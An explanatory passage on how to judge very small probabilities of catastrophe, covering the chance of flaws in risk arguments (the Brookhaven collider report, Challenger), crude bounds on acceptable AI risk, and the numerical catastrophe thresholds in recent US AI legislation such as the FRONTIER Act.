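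Ord and colleagues argue that one in a thousand is a realistic chance of a flaw, citing an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Neither figure directly measures errors in risk assessments. A more relevant example is a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which used about 30 steps of argument to put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹. A one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The report did contain a flaw, because its argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived. The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher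 Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected limit was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that must review such experiments. It mentions a particle physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

The formula depends most on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate. They also consider the objection that a flaw could just as well mean a lower risk, and argue that when the reported figure is tiny, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

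Small probabilities can still be meaningful when people understand the mechanism. Ord and colleagues note that lotteries depend on correctly calculating probabilities below one in a million. Independent analyses also help. If two analyses each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁶, and the extra term in the example falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. If the analyses share one flaw in ten, for instance because they use the same data, both fail with probability about 10⁻⁴, and the term falls only to 10⁻⁷.

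Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever people have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk near 1 in 100. Neither figure was based on large statistical trials, but the 1,000-fold gap between them was a reason for caution. Price also suggests a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species, about one in 10 million, based on the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. That rate is per flight, so at 100,000 flights a day it still allows three or four serious accidents a year, which nobody would accept if each one threatened humanity.

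An upper bound with a stated margin is therefore useful even when the exact figure is not credible. If the bound is above the threshold, the user has a reason to refuse or investigate further. If it is below, the user still needs to consider whether the chance of a flaw in the analysis, multiplied by the harm a flaw could hide, is also small enough.

### Numerical limits in AI legislation

Recent AI legislation in the United States sets numerical thresholds for a catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Before California enacted its law, Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact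 laws* (2025) described similar thresholds in the state's bill of 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws also refer to harm from a single incident.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions and its requirements for company safety frameworks set no numerical limit on the probability of such an incident. Companies would have to publish their thresholds, but these are for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

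The bill's balancing test implies a different limit for each model. If a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 1%. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe could therefore pass as easily as one with a one-in-a-million chance. Dutch flood law, by contrast, states a yearly probability for each stretch of levee. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general form, the societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size.
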